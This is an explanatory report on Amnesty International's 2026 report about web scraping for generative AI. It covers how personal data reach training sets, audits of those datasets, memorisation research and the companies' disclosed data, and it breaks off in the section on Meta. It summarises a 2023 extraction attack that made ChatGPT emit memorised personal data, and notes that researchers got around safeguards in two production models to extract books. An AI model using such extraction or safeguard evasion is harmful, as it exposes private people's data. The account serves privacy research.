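# Amnesty International's 2026 report on data scraping for generative AI

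## What did Amnesty publish, and what does it demand?

On 28 May 2026, the human rights organisation Amnesty International published *Unlawful by design*, a report on the data technology companies use to build generative AI, the kind of software behind chatbots and image generators. Its central finding is that many of the best-known generative AI products depend on "mass invasions of privacy by design". According to Amnesty, the makers of these products collected enormous amounts of material from the web, including personal data, without asking the people it concerns. Amnesty concludes that such products are incompatible with international human rights law and asks governments to prohibit them.

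The words "by design" are important to Amnesty's argument. Amnesty objects to some of the ways people use chatbots, but its main objection is to the gathering of the data, which happens before anyone uses the chatbot. On that view, a code of conduct for users or a filter on the chatbot's answers comes too late to fix the problem, so Amnesty asks for a prohibition as well as better safeguards.

Amnesty classes the document as a research briefing. A copy on the website of Amnesty's Dutch section has a different title, *Violations in the Shell*, but the same index number, POL 40/0996/2026.

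### The basic terms

A generative AI system produces new text, images, sound or video when a user asks for it. It is built around a model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output. At first the model produces nonsense. Developers run it on many examples, called training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the output comes closer to the examples. Large language models, the type behind most chatbots, train mostly on text and learn to predict the next fragment of a passage from what comes before it. Image generators usually learn from pictures paired with captions. Both kinds of model need far more examples than a company could easily write or photograph for itself.

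The web has plenty of training data, and developers usually collect it by web scraping. A scraper is a program that automatically extracts text, images or other data from websites. It often works with a crawler, which follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Developers can run their own crawlers or use data that others have collected. The best-known source of such data is Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of crawled pages. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that brings together national privacy regulators, describes scraping as a common way to collect data in bulk from publicly accessible online services. It notes that people are often unaware that their data is being collected.

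The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This is broader than the everyday meaning and includes a name in a local newspaper, a holiday photograph on a public profile, or a forum post under a nickname that someone could trace to its author. The definition applies whether or not the information is public. Amnesty's own glossary has no entry for the term, although Amnesty's whole case depends on it.

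Amnesty International directs its findings at what it calls "standalone" generative AI systems, meaning products that companies develop and market solely for their generative abilities, with their own interface for direct use. Chatbots and image generators count, but word-processing software with an optional writing assistant does not. Because the definition applies to products rather than models, the same model can be covered when a company sells it as a chatbot but not when a company puts it inside an office program.

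### A desk study

Amnesty's researchers worked from documents. They compared the technical specifications and privacy policies of popular products, where companies had made these available, with human rights treaties and UN bodies' interpretations of them. For facts about training data and harm, they relied on academic papers, reports by other civil society groups, investigative journalism and earlier Amnesty research. They also wrote to the companies, some of which replied. The sources cited in the report's 219 footnotes include computer science conference papers, articles from TechCrunch and Wired, a law firm's note on litigation, and a Gizmodo story about Mark Zuckerberg's remarks to investors.

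The numbers in the report come from other people's work. For instance, the finding that the image generator DALL-E depicted 69.7% of Australian pharmacists as men comes from an Australian study, and the account of ChatGPT leaking pieces of its training data comes from a research team that published its attack in 2023. Amnesty's researchers did not measure any dataset or model themselves. They did not count the personal data in a training dataset or prompt a chatbot to see what it would reveal.

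Relying on existing sources is normal for a legal argument, and Amnesty International had little choice, because companies don't disclose the contents of their newest datasets. But the report can be no better than its sources, some of which are old. Amnesty concedes that it has no data on what GPT-5 was trained on, and calls it "highly likely" that recent models build on crawled data as earlier ones did. The OpenAI model for which such details have been published is GPT-3, from 2020.

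The report also makes some technical errors. Amnesty first lists DALL-E as a generative adversarial network, a design in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A page later, it lists DALL-E among the diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture. The second description is correct for DALL-E 2 and its successor. Elsewhere, Amnesty explains parameters as the "number of predictive models" that decide what to do with an input, though it correctly defines them in the glossary as variables that training adjusts. These errors suggest that the report is a poor source on how the technology works, but they don't affect the legal case, which depends on where the data came from and hardly at all on the architecture.

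Amnesty describes the document as "an advocacy and legal analysis tool" for civil society groups that want to challenge AI companies or states that use their products. The report argues one side and summarizes the companies' answers near the end.

### What the report covers

The supply chain for an AI product includes chip makers, data centre operators, crawlers, model developers and the workers who label data. Amnesty International examines one part of it, which it calls the "data pipeline". This covers how companies collect and process training data, how they scale up their models, and what the models output. Amnesty assesses the pipeline against four rights: privacy, equality and non-discrimination, freedom of expression, and freedom of thought.

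In practice the report covers more than scraping. One section deals with the electricity and water that data centres consume, which Amnesty treats as a material input to the pipeline. Others cover biased outputs, automated moderation of social media, and people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement. A background chapter even covers military uses of AI in Gaza and Iran. Scraping connects these topics, since Amnesty traces much of the bias, and part of the growth in data centres, to the decision to train on as much of the web as possible. The connection is stronger for some of Amnesty's charges than for others.

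Amnesty leaves out "narrow" AI such as facial recognition, predictive policing and automated decisions on benefits, because it has covered these in other publications. It mentions copyright, competition law and the use of children's data only as related areas for which its analysis has implications. It also sets aside small language models, which are often built for one field and trained on less data, but cites them as evidence that generative AI does not need mass scraping.

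The systems under examination are seven products or model families from six companies:

| System | Company | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | text, in conversation |
| DALL-E | OpenAI | images |
| Gemini | Google | text and other media |
| LLaMA | Meta | text |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | text |
| Midjourney | Midjourney | images |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | images |

So Amnesty makes the charge against Meta, DeepSeek and Stability AI as well as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney. It documents the charge better for some companies than for others, and gives no account of DeepSeek's training data. The list omits two prominent developers, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic. The background chapter mentions xAI's Grok in a chronology of product launches and Anthropic's Claude in a passage on the US military, but Amnesty does not examine the training data of either model.

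### Public material, personal data

Amnesty International describes the "massive collection of publicly available data, including personal data, from the internet". The data is typically something anyone with a browser could look up, such as a public post, a news article that names someone, or a picture on an open web page. The common summary of the report, that AI companies took people's private data, is therefore misleading. *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, the press release published the same day as the report, refers to "billions of public online posts and images", which companies often used without the explicit consent of the people who made them or appear in them.

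Not all of the data Amnesty describes was meant for public view. Amnesty cites a report that crawlers have collected patients' medical images. It also notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta collect data from their own users, including what people type into ChatGPT and, at Google, conversation history and location. However, this user data is not collected by scraping, and the prohibition Amnesty wants concerns scraping.

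Amnesty has to defend the claim that people keep a right to privacy in information that is already public, and that collecting such information in bulk can violate that right. This is harder to defend than the claim that companies violate privacy by breaking into private accounts, which hardly anyone would dispute.

Press coverage has also blurred the demand. Sky TG24 titled its 2026 Italian article *Amnesty vuole vietare l'IA generativa perché pericolosa. Ha ragione?* ("Amnesty wants to ban generative AI because it is dangerous. Is it right?"). The legal news site JURIST, in *Amnesty International raises concerns about use of unlawful data collection systems*, reported that Amnesty wants to ban the systems that collect the data. Amnesty actually wants to prohibit finished products, but only standalone ones whose makers obtained the training data through unlawful scraping. The Italian headline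 is still closer to the practical effect than it looks, because such a ban could cover nearly every leading chatbot. Amnesty itself writes that most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping for training data".

### The demands

The prohibition is the first recommendation to states. In it, Amnesty International defines unlawful web scraping as the bulk collection of training data from the web "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". The press release omits this qualification.

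Amnesty's formal recommendation and its conclusion, which are on the same page, define the ban differently. The recommendation bases the ban on scraping alone, while the conclusion also calls for prohibiting standalone systems that "have demonstrated patterns of discrimination". If a chatbot trained entirely on licensed text gave racist answers, states would have to prohibit it under the conclusion. The list of recommendations would only require them to stop using AI where it worsens inequality, under a separate, weaker item. Amnesty does not explain which version it prefers.

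The other requests to states are more conventional:

- laws that force companies to disclose how they collect training data, and that make them accountable along the whole supply chain;
- a legal duty on technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence, meaning a continuing process of finding and dealing with the harm their business may do, with an impact assessment before any generative AI system goes into use;
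- environmental impact assessments for data centres, and human rights assessments that reach back to chips and the minerals in them;
- consultation with affected communities, led by independent bodies;
- an effective remedy for people whose rights a company has infringed, wherever the harm occurs, and public education about those rights.

Amnesty says companies should stop "unlawful non-consensual web scraping of personal data for AI training purposes". It also asks them to publish the risks they find and what they do about them, set up complaint procedures that are open to everyone, and remove discriminatory bias from their models, or withdraw the models if they cannot. On social media, Amnesty wants moderation rules that respect human rights and more investment in languages other than English. For these requests, Amnesty draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a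 non-binding standard from 2011 that sets out what companies owe to the people their business affects.

Amnesty asks companies to stop scraping, but does not ask them to delete the data they have already collected or retrain the models that learned from it. Only the ban it asks states to impose would affect existing products, because it covers systems whose makers have already used unlawful scraping. Amnesty gives no timetable or transition period for the ban and names no authority to decide which products it covers, so it is unclear whether the ban would work in practice.

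Amnesty wants the UN and regional organisations to set international standards against generative AI that is incompatible with human rights by design, set clear rules on accountability and redress, and support independent monitoring. This would include monitoring by the UN's special procedures, the independent experts who report to its Human Rights Council on particular subjects or countries.

### Amnesty's earlier campaigns

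Amnesty had used the report's central idea before, in *Surveillance Giants*, its November 2019 study of the advertising business of Google and Facebook. Those companies offered free services and earned their money from their users' personal data. Amnesty International's *Facebook and Google’s pervasive surveillance poses an unprecedented danger to human rights* (2019), which announced the study, called this business model "inherently incompatible with the right to privacy". Amnesty called for the model's "radical transformation". The 2026 report cites the study as a precedent and goes further by asking states to prohibit the products.

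The other precedent is Amnesty's campaign against facial recognition, "Ban the Scan", which it launched on 26 January 2021, beginning in New York City (Amnesty International, 2021). The campaign aims to end a technology that Amnesty regards as mass surveillance and a driver of racist policing. Scraping was already part of the complaint. Scottish Legal News' *Calls to ban facial recognition technology over racism and protest impact* reported at the launch that developers can build such systems by scraping millions of images from social media profiles and driver's licences without consent.

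The report on generative AI relies heavily on the comparison with facial recognition. A system that identifies a face in a crowd needs a reference database of faces, which its makers usually compile without the knowledge of the people in it. Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance of this kind is never a proportionate interference with privacy, and it describes the scraping of training data as "analogous". If the analogy holds, scraping is also disproportionate, and there is little need to weigh its benefits against the interference with privacy. An obvious reply is that a face database exists to identify individuals, while a language model learns from text in order to write more text. Much of the legal dispute is about how much that difference in purpose matters.

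"Ban the Scan" also included fieldwork. Amnesty International UK reported that digital volunteers had mapped more than 25,500 CCTV cameras across New York, and that neighbourhoods with more non-white residents were watched more closely. The 2026 report contains no comparable fieldwork. Its basic charge was not new either. *Large language models and data protection*, an August 2024 explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, had already described language models as the product of "indiscriminate data scraping". Amnesty added the human rights framework and the demand for a ban.

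A second call for a ban followed within weeks. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), published in June, covers risk profiling, the calculation of how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule, which authorities use to decide whom to investigate. This report too is largely a survey of academic literature, but it also builds on more than a decade of Amnesty's own research into government systems and draws cases from nine countries, including the Netherlands, Denmark and Australia. Amnesty wants states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. In the accompanying statement, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), it extends this demand to systems in which a human makes the final decision, and asks authorities to stop using them until the laws are in place. The May report contains no such interim demand,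 and it concerns commercial products that people choose to use, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, rather than a practice that public authorities impose on people.

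## How do personal data get into a model, and can they come out again?

Several steps lie between a web page and a chatbot's answer, and personal data can drop out at any of them. In an invented example, Nora Vell teaches the piano in a small town. Her web page gives her name and telephone number and shows a photograph of her at the piano. In the page's code, the photograph has a short description for blind visitors: "Nora Vell, piano teacher, at home". The page's text and the photograph enter AI systems by different routes.

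### The route of the text

A crawler follows a link to the page, perhaps from a list of local music teachers, and copies the page. This step neither targets personal data nor filters it out. Common Crawl, the archive from which many developers start, has stored pages since 2008. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. It has no pages that require a login, so much of social media is missing, but anyone can open Nora Vell's page.

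*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) lists three forms in which Common Crawl offers its data: the raw response from each website's server, a metadata file, and a plain text file. The plain text of this page would include the teacher's name and number. The archive records the address of the photograph, which stays on her website. Developers used filtered versions of Common Crawl to train GPT-3 and open models such as BLOOM and Falcon.

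The raw archive is full of repeated pages, leftover code, hate speech and pornography, which make poor training material, so developers filter it. Some use fixed rules, and others use a second model that scores each page for quality. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the experimental models in *Hubble* on the DCLM corpus, which was filtered from Common Crawl using such a scoring model. A piano teacher's short page might well score too low, in which case her data would be left out of the training set.

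Some developers also search for personal data at this stage. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) describes how the developers of three open datasets do this. Dolma's developers used regular expressions, which are search patterns for strings with a fixed form, such as email addresses. Common Corpus's developers added Microsoft's detection tool Presidio and replaced the personal data it found. The developers of the newer Dolma 3 use a language model, but only on some of the data, such as PDF documents. A search pattern would probably catch Nora Vell's telephone number if she wrote it in a standard format, but it would miss her name, because names have no fixed form.

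Next, developers remove duplicates, because the same page can turn up in many monthly crawls and training on every copy would waste computing power. But the same fact can remain in several texts that are worded differently. If a music association, a business directory and a concert programme all print Nora Vell's number with different text around it, all three pages can survive.

Developers then mix the filtered web text with other sources, such as books, research papers and computer code. One well-known mixture, the Pile, from 2020, has 22 parts and 383 billion tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text that a language model processes. If Nora Vell's page is still in the data, her number affects a few of the many small adjustments that training makes to the model's parameters. The finished model runs without the archive and contains no file with her page in it.

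### The route of the photograph

For an image generator, the description that Nora Vell wrote for blind visitors serves as the photograph's caption. LAION-5B, a public list of image links that several companies used, was built by searching Common Crawl for images with such descriptions. Each pair was then run through CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, and pairs with good scores were kept. A photograph of a woman at a piano would probably pass with the caption "Nora Vell, piano teacher, at home" and fail with "IMG 2041", whether or not she had agreed.

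Amnesty's figure of "at least 2.3 billion images" for LAION-5B is too cautious. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at five billion pairs of images and captions. The paper studies LAION-5B's successor, DataComp CommonPool, which a group of researchers released in April 2023. They took image links and captions from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022 and managed to download 16.8 billion images. They then discarded pornographic and other offensive material, ran a program that marks faces, and removed images that also occur in standard tests. That left 12.8 billion pairs.

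Both datasets contain links and captions, but not the images. Anyone who wants to train on them runs a script that downloads each image from the website hosting it. So if Nora Vell deletes her photograph, later users of the list will not get it, but earlier users keep their copies, and the caption with her name stays on the list. When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, and in about a fifth of those cases the website refused access. They also describe a person who found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that removal was up to the website, because LAION did not host the images.

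### Counting personal data in the datasets

Researchers have made systematic counts of personal data, at least in datasets that are open to inspection.

Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They used Presidio and keyword searches to flag possible personal data in the captions and in text visible in the images. They then checked flagged items by eye, because Presidio often flagged random strings of digits as account or identity numbers. The confirmed items included credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. In 142 cases a caption or image gave someone's full name together with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Many of those came from news articles, and some concerned celebrities.

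The most reliable count is of CVs and job applications. A keyword search produced 3,634 images that the researchers could still download, of which 805 showed a legible document that was not an obvious fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found a person online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched at least three details. Scaling up to the full dataset gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such images, or about one in every 76,000 images in the dataset. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed some documents and some applicants have no public profile. Of the 168 documents, 112 gave a physical address, and some listed a disability, children's birth dates or referees' telephone numbers.

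The estimate for faces is much larger. CommonPool's download script blurs the faces that the marking program found. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and found 854 that contained human faces but in which the first program had marked none. This implies that the full dataset has 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. However, most of those faces occupied fewer than 400 pixels, too few to recognise many people from the face alone.

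For text, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the whole of the Pile for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They checked a sample of the hits by hand and used the error rate to correct the totals:

| Type | Hits in the Pile | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
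| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| US and Canadian telephone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 |
| The same, written with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 |

Nearly four in five strings that looked like ordinary telephone numbers were something else, such as part numbers or a constant in a computer program, so any audit that reports raw hits will exaggerate the amount of personal data. But the count leaves out telephone numbers from the rest of the world and names, which are by far the most common personal data in web text. It also doesn't separate personal email addresses from companies' general ones.

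Sensitive facts about named people are rarer. Minamoto and colleagues took 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl and found personal names in 1.06 million. They then looked for the categories that Japanese law protects most strictly, such as medical history, criminal record and creed. They counted a text only if two small language models both flagged it and a larger model confirmed the result. This left 1,216 texts, about one in 2,100 of the original set. Medical history and disability were the most frequent subjects.

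The true number is probably several times 1,216. The researchers wanted clean examples for training a detector and accepted that they would miss many. One of the small models on its own had flagged 72,262 texts, and of 100 checked by hand, 11 had been flagged correctly. If that rate held for all the flagged texts, there would be nearly 8,000 such texts, or 0.3% of the full sample. This is only a rough guess, because so few were checked.

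These audits support the first part of Amnesty's case better than its own sources do. Large scraped datasets contain personal data, some of it very sensitive, and filters miss much of it. But the audits cover open datasets, and the leading companies don't publish theirs.

### Learning patterns and memorising passages

A language model learns from millions of pages like Nora Vell's that music teachers tend to mention lessons, prices and children, and that a telephone number often follows the word "call". This general learning depends little on any single page. The model could write a convincing page for a teacher who doesn't exist, with a made-up number. By contrast, a model has memorised a passage if it gives that particular passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data.

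A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that a telephone number has ten digits and that each digit is one token. A model with no information about the number would give each digit a probability of about 0.1, so the chance of producing the whole number would be about one in ten billion. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.99, which general knowledge about piano teachers could not do, the chance is about 90%.

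Repetition increases memorisation because each appearance of a passage in training pushes the parameters in the same direction. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments, which found that memorisation grows with the number of repetitions, the size of the model, and the amount of original text that the tester supplies as a lead-in. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) adds that rare or unique sequences are also prone to memorisation. The two findings are compatible, because a passage can be unlike any other text and still occur many times. The digits of a telephone number, for example, follow no pattern that the model could learn from other pages, so it can predict them only by memorising them.

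In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly by inserting texts into the training data a known number of times. The texts included artificial biographies with names, birthdays and other details. Each text appeared between 0 and 256 times in a corpus of either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The risk of memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. The models memorised a password that appeared once in the smaller corpus better than the same password in the larger one. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

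This is moderately good news for Nora Vell if her number appears on only one page. Commercial models train on far more text than *Hubble*'s models did (Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3), so a single mention is heavily diluted. But commercial models are also much larger than *Hubble*'s, which had at most eight billion parameters, and larger models memorise more. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger at commercial scale. Either way, someone whose number appears on hundreds of pages is at greater risk.

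### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

Amnesty's evidence that personal data can come out again is a November 2023 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. It examined how much training data an outsider could recover without already knowing what the data contained.

The researchers began with open models, whose training data they could search. They had each model generate a billion tokens and looked for stretches of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data word for word. Depending on the model, they found between several hundred thousand and several million different matching 50-token sequences.

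ChatGPT seemed far safer at first, because with a similar method only 0.02% of the tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, belonged to a copied passage. The researchers suspected that the model's later training as a polite conversational assistant was keeping it from reproducing text it had memorised. They found an unusual kind of request that made it drop its conversational style and produce raw web text, some of it copied. Because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, they checked for copying by comparing the output with nine terabytes of text from public datasets.

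The researchers spent $200 in fees and recovered over 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest with more than 4,000 characters. They then searched 15,000 outputs for names with birthdays, telephone numbers, email and postal addresses, social media handles and similar details, and checked whether each detail occurred in the public datasets. They found memorised personal data in 16.9% of these outputs. When an output appeared to contain personal data, the data were real in 85.8% of cases. The researchers said the details belonged to dozens of people.

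The 16.9% is a share of what the attack produced, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT disclosed personal data in ordinary use. Amnesty also writes that users can get chatbots to reveal "gigabytes of training data", which follows the wording of the study's abstract. Nasr and colleagues did extract gigabytes from open models. For ChatGPT, they estimated a gigabyte from the 10,000 passages rather than recovering that much, assuming that further queries would have kept producing new text much as they did for the open model GPT-Neo. They expected the real figure to be higher still.

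Their attack worked on only one of the commercial models they tried, gpt-3.5-turbo. They told OpenAI about it in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The study still convincingly shows that a popular chatbot had memorised scraped personal data and could be made to disclose it, but it is weak evidence about products several generations newer.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The newer research is more careful about what counts as a leak, and its findings on personal data conflict.

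Subramani and colleagues report the higher rates. They took 483 confirmed items of personal data from the Pile and gave models trained on the Pile up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item. The largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9B, completed 13.6% of the items exactly. It completed email addresses most often, at 42 of 214, compared with 6 of 142 telephone numbers. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7% of all items.

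Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, suspect that such results come from guessing. If a page introduces Nora Vell of the Hillside Music School and the next item is an email address, anyone could guess nora.vell@ followed by the school's domain. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of telephone numbers. In nearly all successes, those tokens already contained most of the answer, for example a fax number that differed from the telephone number in the last digit or two. When the researchers excluded such hints, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. Asking for a named person's details also rarely worked. The largest model gave the right email address in 0.06% of attempts and the right telephone number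 in fewer than 0.01%.

The two studies used different models and different training data, so they don't contradict each other outright. Subramani and colleagues didn't screen out hints, and some of the email addresses in their study were probably easy to guess. Both studies found telephone numbers much harder to recover than email addresses, as one would expect if some of the recovered details were guesses. But excluding every case with strong hints may also exclude some real memorisation, since a model can memorise a guessable address. Even a correct guess can reveal an address that a person wanted to keep from strangers.

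Models also invent personal data, so a tester who collects telephone numbers from a model's output does not know which are real. *Hubble* and the Pythia tests avoid this problem because the researchers know the correct answers. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment with the Enron corpus, about half a million emails from a failed energy company. About 27 of the roughly 1,630 email addresses in the model's output were real ones from the training data, as were about 15 of the roughly 940 telephone numbers.

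A better test is to compare texts that were in the training data with similar texts that were not. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) formalised this test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They measure the probability that a model gives to the suspect passage and to comparable passages written after the model was trained. If the suspect passage scores higher than all of 999 such controls, the risk of a false alarm is at most one in a thousand. The open model OLMo 2 correctly completed the next ten tokens in 7.54% of cases on Wikipedia articles, but it also did so in 1.84% of cases on articles written too late for it to have seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

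The same method also detects memorisation that no user would notice. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B on books, a passage could count as memorised even if the model's chance of producing it was as low as one in 10<sup>27</sup>, because a comparable passage it had not been trained on would have had a still lower chance. Nobody could obtain such a passage by prompting the model repeatedly, and Cooper and colleagues call a passage "extractable" only if a model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

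Commercial products can reproduce some memorised text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four leading models in August and September 2025. They recovered nearly all of a famous children's novel from one, large parts of it from two others, and about 4% from the fourth. They recovered far less of most other books they tried. The researchers first had to get around safeguards in two of the models, including the one that yielded nearly the whole novel. Those safeguards had hidden the text without removing it from the model. But the study concerns books, and a bestseller is an extreme case of repeated text, so the results don't show that the same models would disclose a telephone number from one small website.

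*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026) tested eight models and ran studies with several hundred EU residents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave 11 features of ordinary people with at least 60% accuracy. These included gender, hair colour and languages, which a stranger could often guess from the name alone. For well-known people, the models confidently produced many kinds of personal data. Asking a model directly whether it has information about someone is no substitute for such tests. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li, 2026) found that a model's answer reflects what is typical of its training data and is a poor guide to what it can recall.

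The evidence on image generators is older. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, given captions from their training data, produced pictures almost identical to the originals. Other researchers trained Stable Diffusion further and then extracted training images without using the captions. So an image generator can in principle reproduce a photograph like Nora Vell's. These experiments don't establish how often current products do this.

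### Collection, storage and disclosure

The evidence therefore concerns three separate events: someone collects personal data, a model stores them, and a product discloses them to a user. Finding Nora Vell's number in Common Crawl would prove that a crawler had collected it, but not that any model had memorised it, since a filter may have dropped the page or a single mention may have left no detectable trace. Even proof that a model had memorised the number would not show that a user could extract it. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about their own audit, writing that personal data in a training set need not leak from the model.

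It is just as risky to infer from a chatbot's answers what was in its training data. If a chatbot gives out the correct number, it may have memorised it, but many chatbots can also search the web and may have found it on her page. If it gives out a correct email address, it may have guessed it. If it gives out nothing, that is no evidence that the developer left her page out of the training data. Cooper and colleagues stress that a failed extraction doesn't prove that a text was absent from the training data, or that the model hasn't memorised it. In the 2023 study, when the researchers gave ChatGPT the true beginnings of passages it had demonstrably memorised, it continued them correctly in only 3.5% of cases.

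Amnesty objects mainly to the collection of personal data, and that objection would hold even if no chatbot had ever disclosed a telephone number. The ChatGPT attack supports a further charge, that mass collection creates a risk of leaks, but the evidence for it is mixed. It is strong for one model from 2023 and for text that is repeated very often, and weak for a private person's details that appear once or twice online. A company that shows its chatbot rarely discloses such details has a good answer to this charge, but Nora Vell could still object that the company copied her page without asking.

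## Is the report right about what each company used?

Amnesty International is right on its main point, since all six companies have trained models on material from the public web. The report is less reliable on the details. It covers the companies' data in about three pages and relies mostly on news articles and privacy policies, even where a technical paper or a company's own disclosure would have been better evidence. Much of this account concerns models that the companies have since replaced, and it gives no evidence for DeepSeek.

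### OpenAI

Amnesty writes that up to 60% of the training data for "systems like ChatGPT" came from Common Crawl. It attributes the other 40% to OpenAI's engineers, who reportedly added "a broad roster of materials including novels, scripts and artwork". Amnesty's source for the 40% is a 2024 law journal article about copyright. OpenAI had published the real figures four years earlier in its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020):

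| Dataset | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Share of training mix | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

The two share columns differ because OpenAI drew more often on the datasets it considered better, instead of using each in proportion to its size. Training ran through 300 billion tokens in total, which meant more than three passes over Wikipedia but less than half a pass over the Common Crawl text. If Nora Vell's page had survived the filter, the chance that GPT-3 trained on it would have been about 44%.

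Amnesty's 60% is correct as Common Crawl's share of the mix, but its description of the rest is wrong. More than half of the remaining 40% was WebText2, an enlarged version of a dataset that OpenAI had made by scraping pages popular on the social media site Reddit, as *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) explains. Common Crawl and WebText2 together make up 82% of the mix, or 85% with Wikipedia. (The published shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The figures for WebText2 also don't quite agree, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes. With the lower figure of 2.9, the scraped share is about 81%.)

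The two book collections make up the other 16%. OpenAI calls them "internet-based" but had not released them when *A Survey of Large Language Models* came out in 2023, so outsiders could not check whether they included scripts. They can't have included artwork in the ordinary sense, because GPT-3 was trained only on text. Amnesty therefore understated OpenAI's dependence on scraping by more than 20 percentage points.

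In another respect, Amnesty overstates how much data OpenAI used. It reports that Common Crawl at the time covered at least 60 million domains, scraped over 12 years. Those figures describe the whole archive, but OpenAI used only 41 monthly portions from 2016 to 2019. It then filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes, about one-eightieth, by keeping pages that resembled high-quality reference texts. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates and added the other datasets, but none of these steps was meant to remove personal data.

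Amnesty also calls GPT-3 the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT, and its press release names GPT-3 as the OpenAI model under examination. But when OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it said it had built the chatbot on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI has published no comparable table for that model. The GPT-3 figures are therefore only indirect evidence about the first ChatGPT, and very weak evidence about its successors.

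OpenAI's statement under a California disclosure law, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is better evidence about current models. OpenAI lists publicly available data among its sources, along with data from partner companies, users, and human trainers and researchers. It says that its datasets contain trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and video, and that some of the data "may include personal information", although it takes steps to reduce the amount. Amnesty's guess that newer models also depend on public web data therefore looks sound. Oddly, OpenAI says it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, a year after it published the GPT-3 paper. Presumably the statement leaves out older systems.

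Amnesty cites nothing about the training data of DALL-E, the other OpenAI product on its list.

### Google

According to Amnesty, Gemini relies on the web crawling infrastructure of Google Search. Amnesty cites a July 2023 article in The Verge about a change to Google's privacy policy, which now stated that Google would use public web data to train its AI models. Google announced Gemini five months later, and the policy shows what Google allows itself to do, not which pages it used for Gemini. Amnesty admits that little is known about which pages those were.

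To fill the gap, Amnesty cites LaMDA, a language model that Google described in February 2022 and trained on 1.56 trillion words of public data and web text. This is reasonable evidence of how Google works, and Amnesty says openly that LaMDA is a predecessor of Gemini. But LaMDA came out almost two years before Gemini and handled only text, while Gemini also takes images, audio and video.

The evidence for scraped images was better. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues noted in *LAION-5B* (2022) that Google's researchers trained the image generator Imagen on part of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. This documents Google's use of scraped images to train a model, although Imagen isn't one of the seven systems Amnesty examined.

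### Meta

Amnesty writes that Meta's LLaMA "relies on an internally developed web crawler", Meta External Agent. It cites an August 2024 Fortune article, which said Meta had launched the crawler the month before. Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, so the crawler can't have collected that model's data, though it may have collected data for later ones. Amnesty's chronology also misdates the release to December 2023, though the accompanying footnote gives the correct date.

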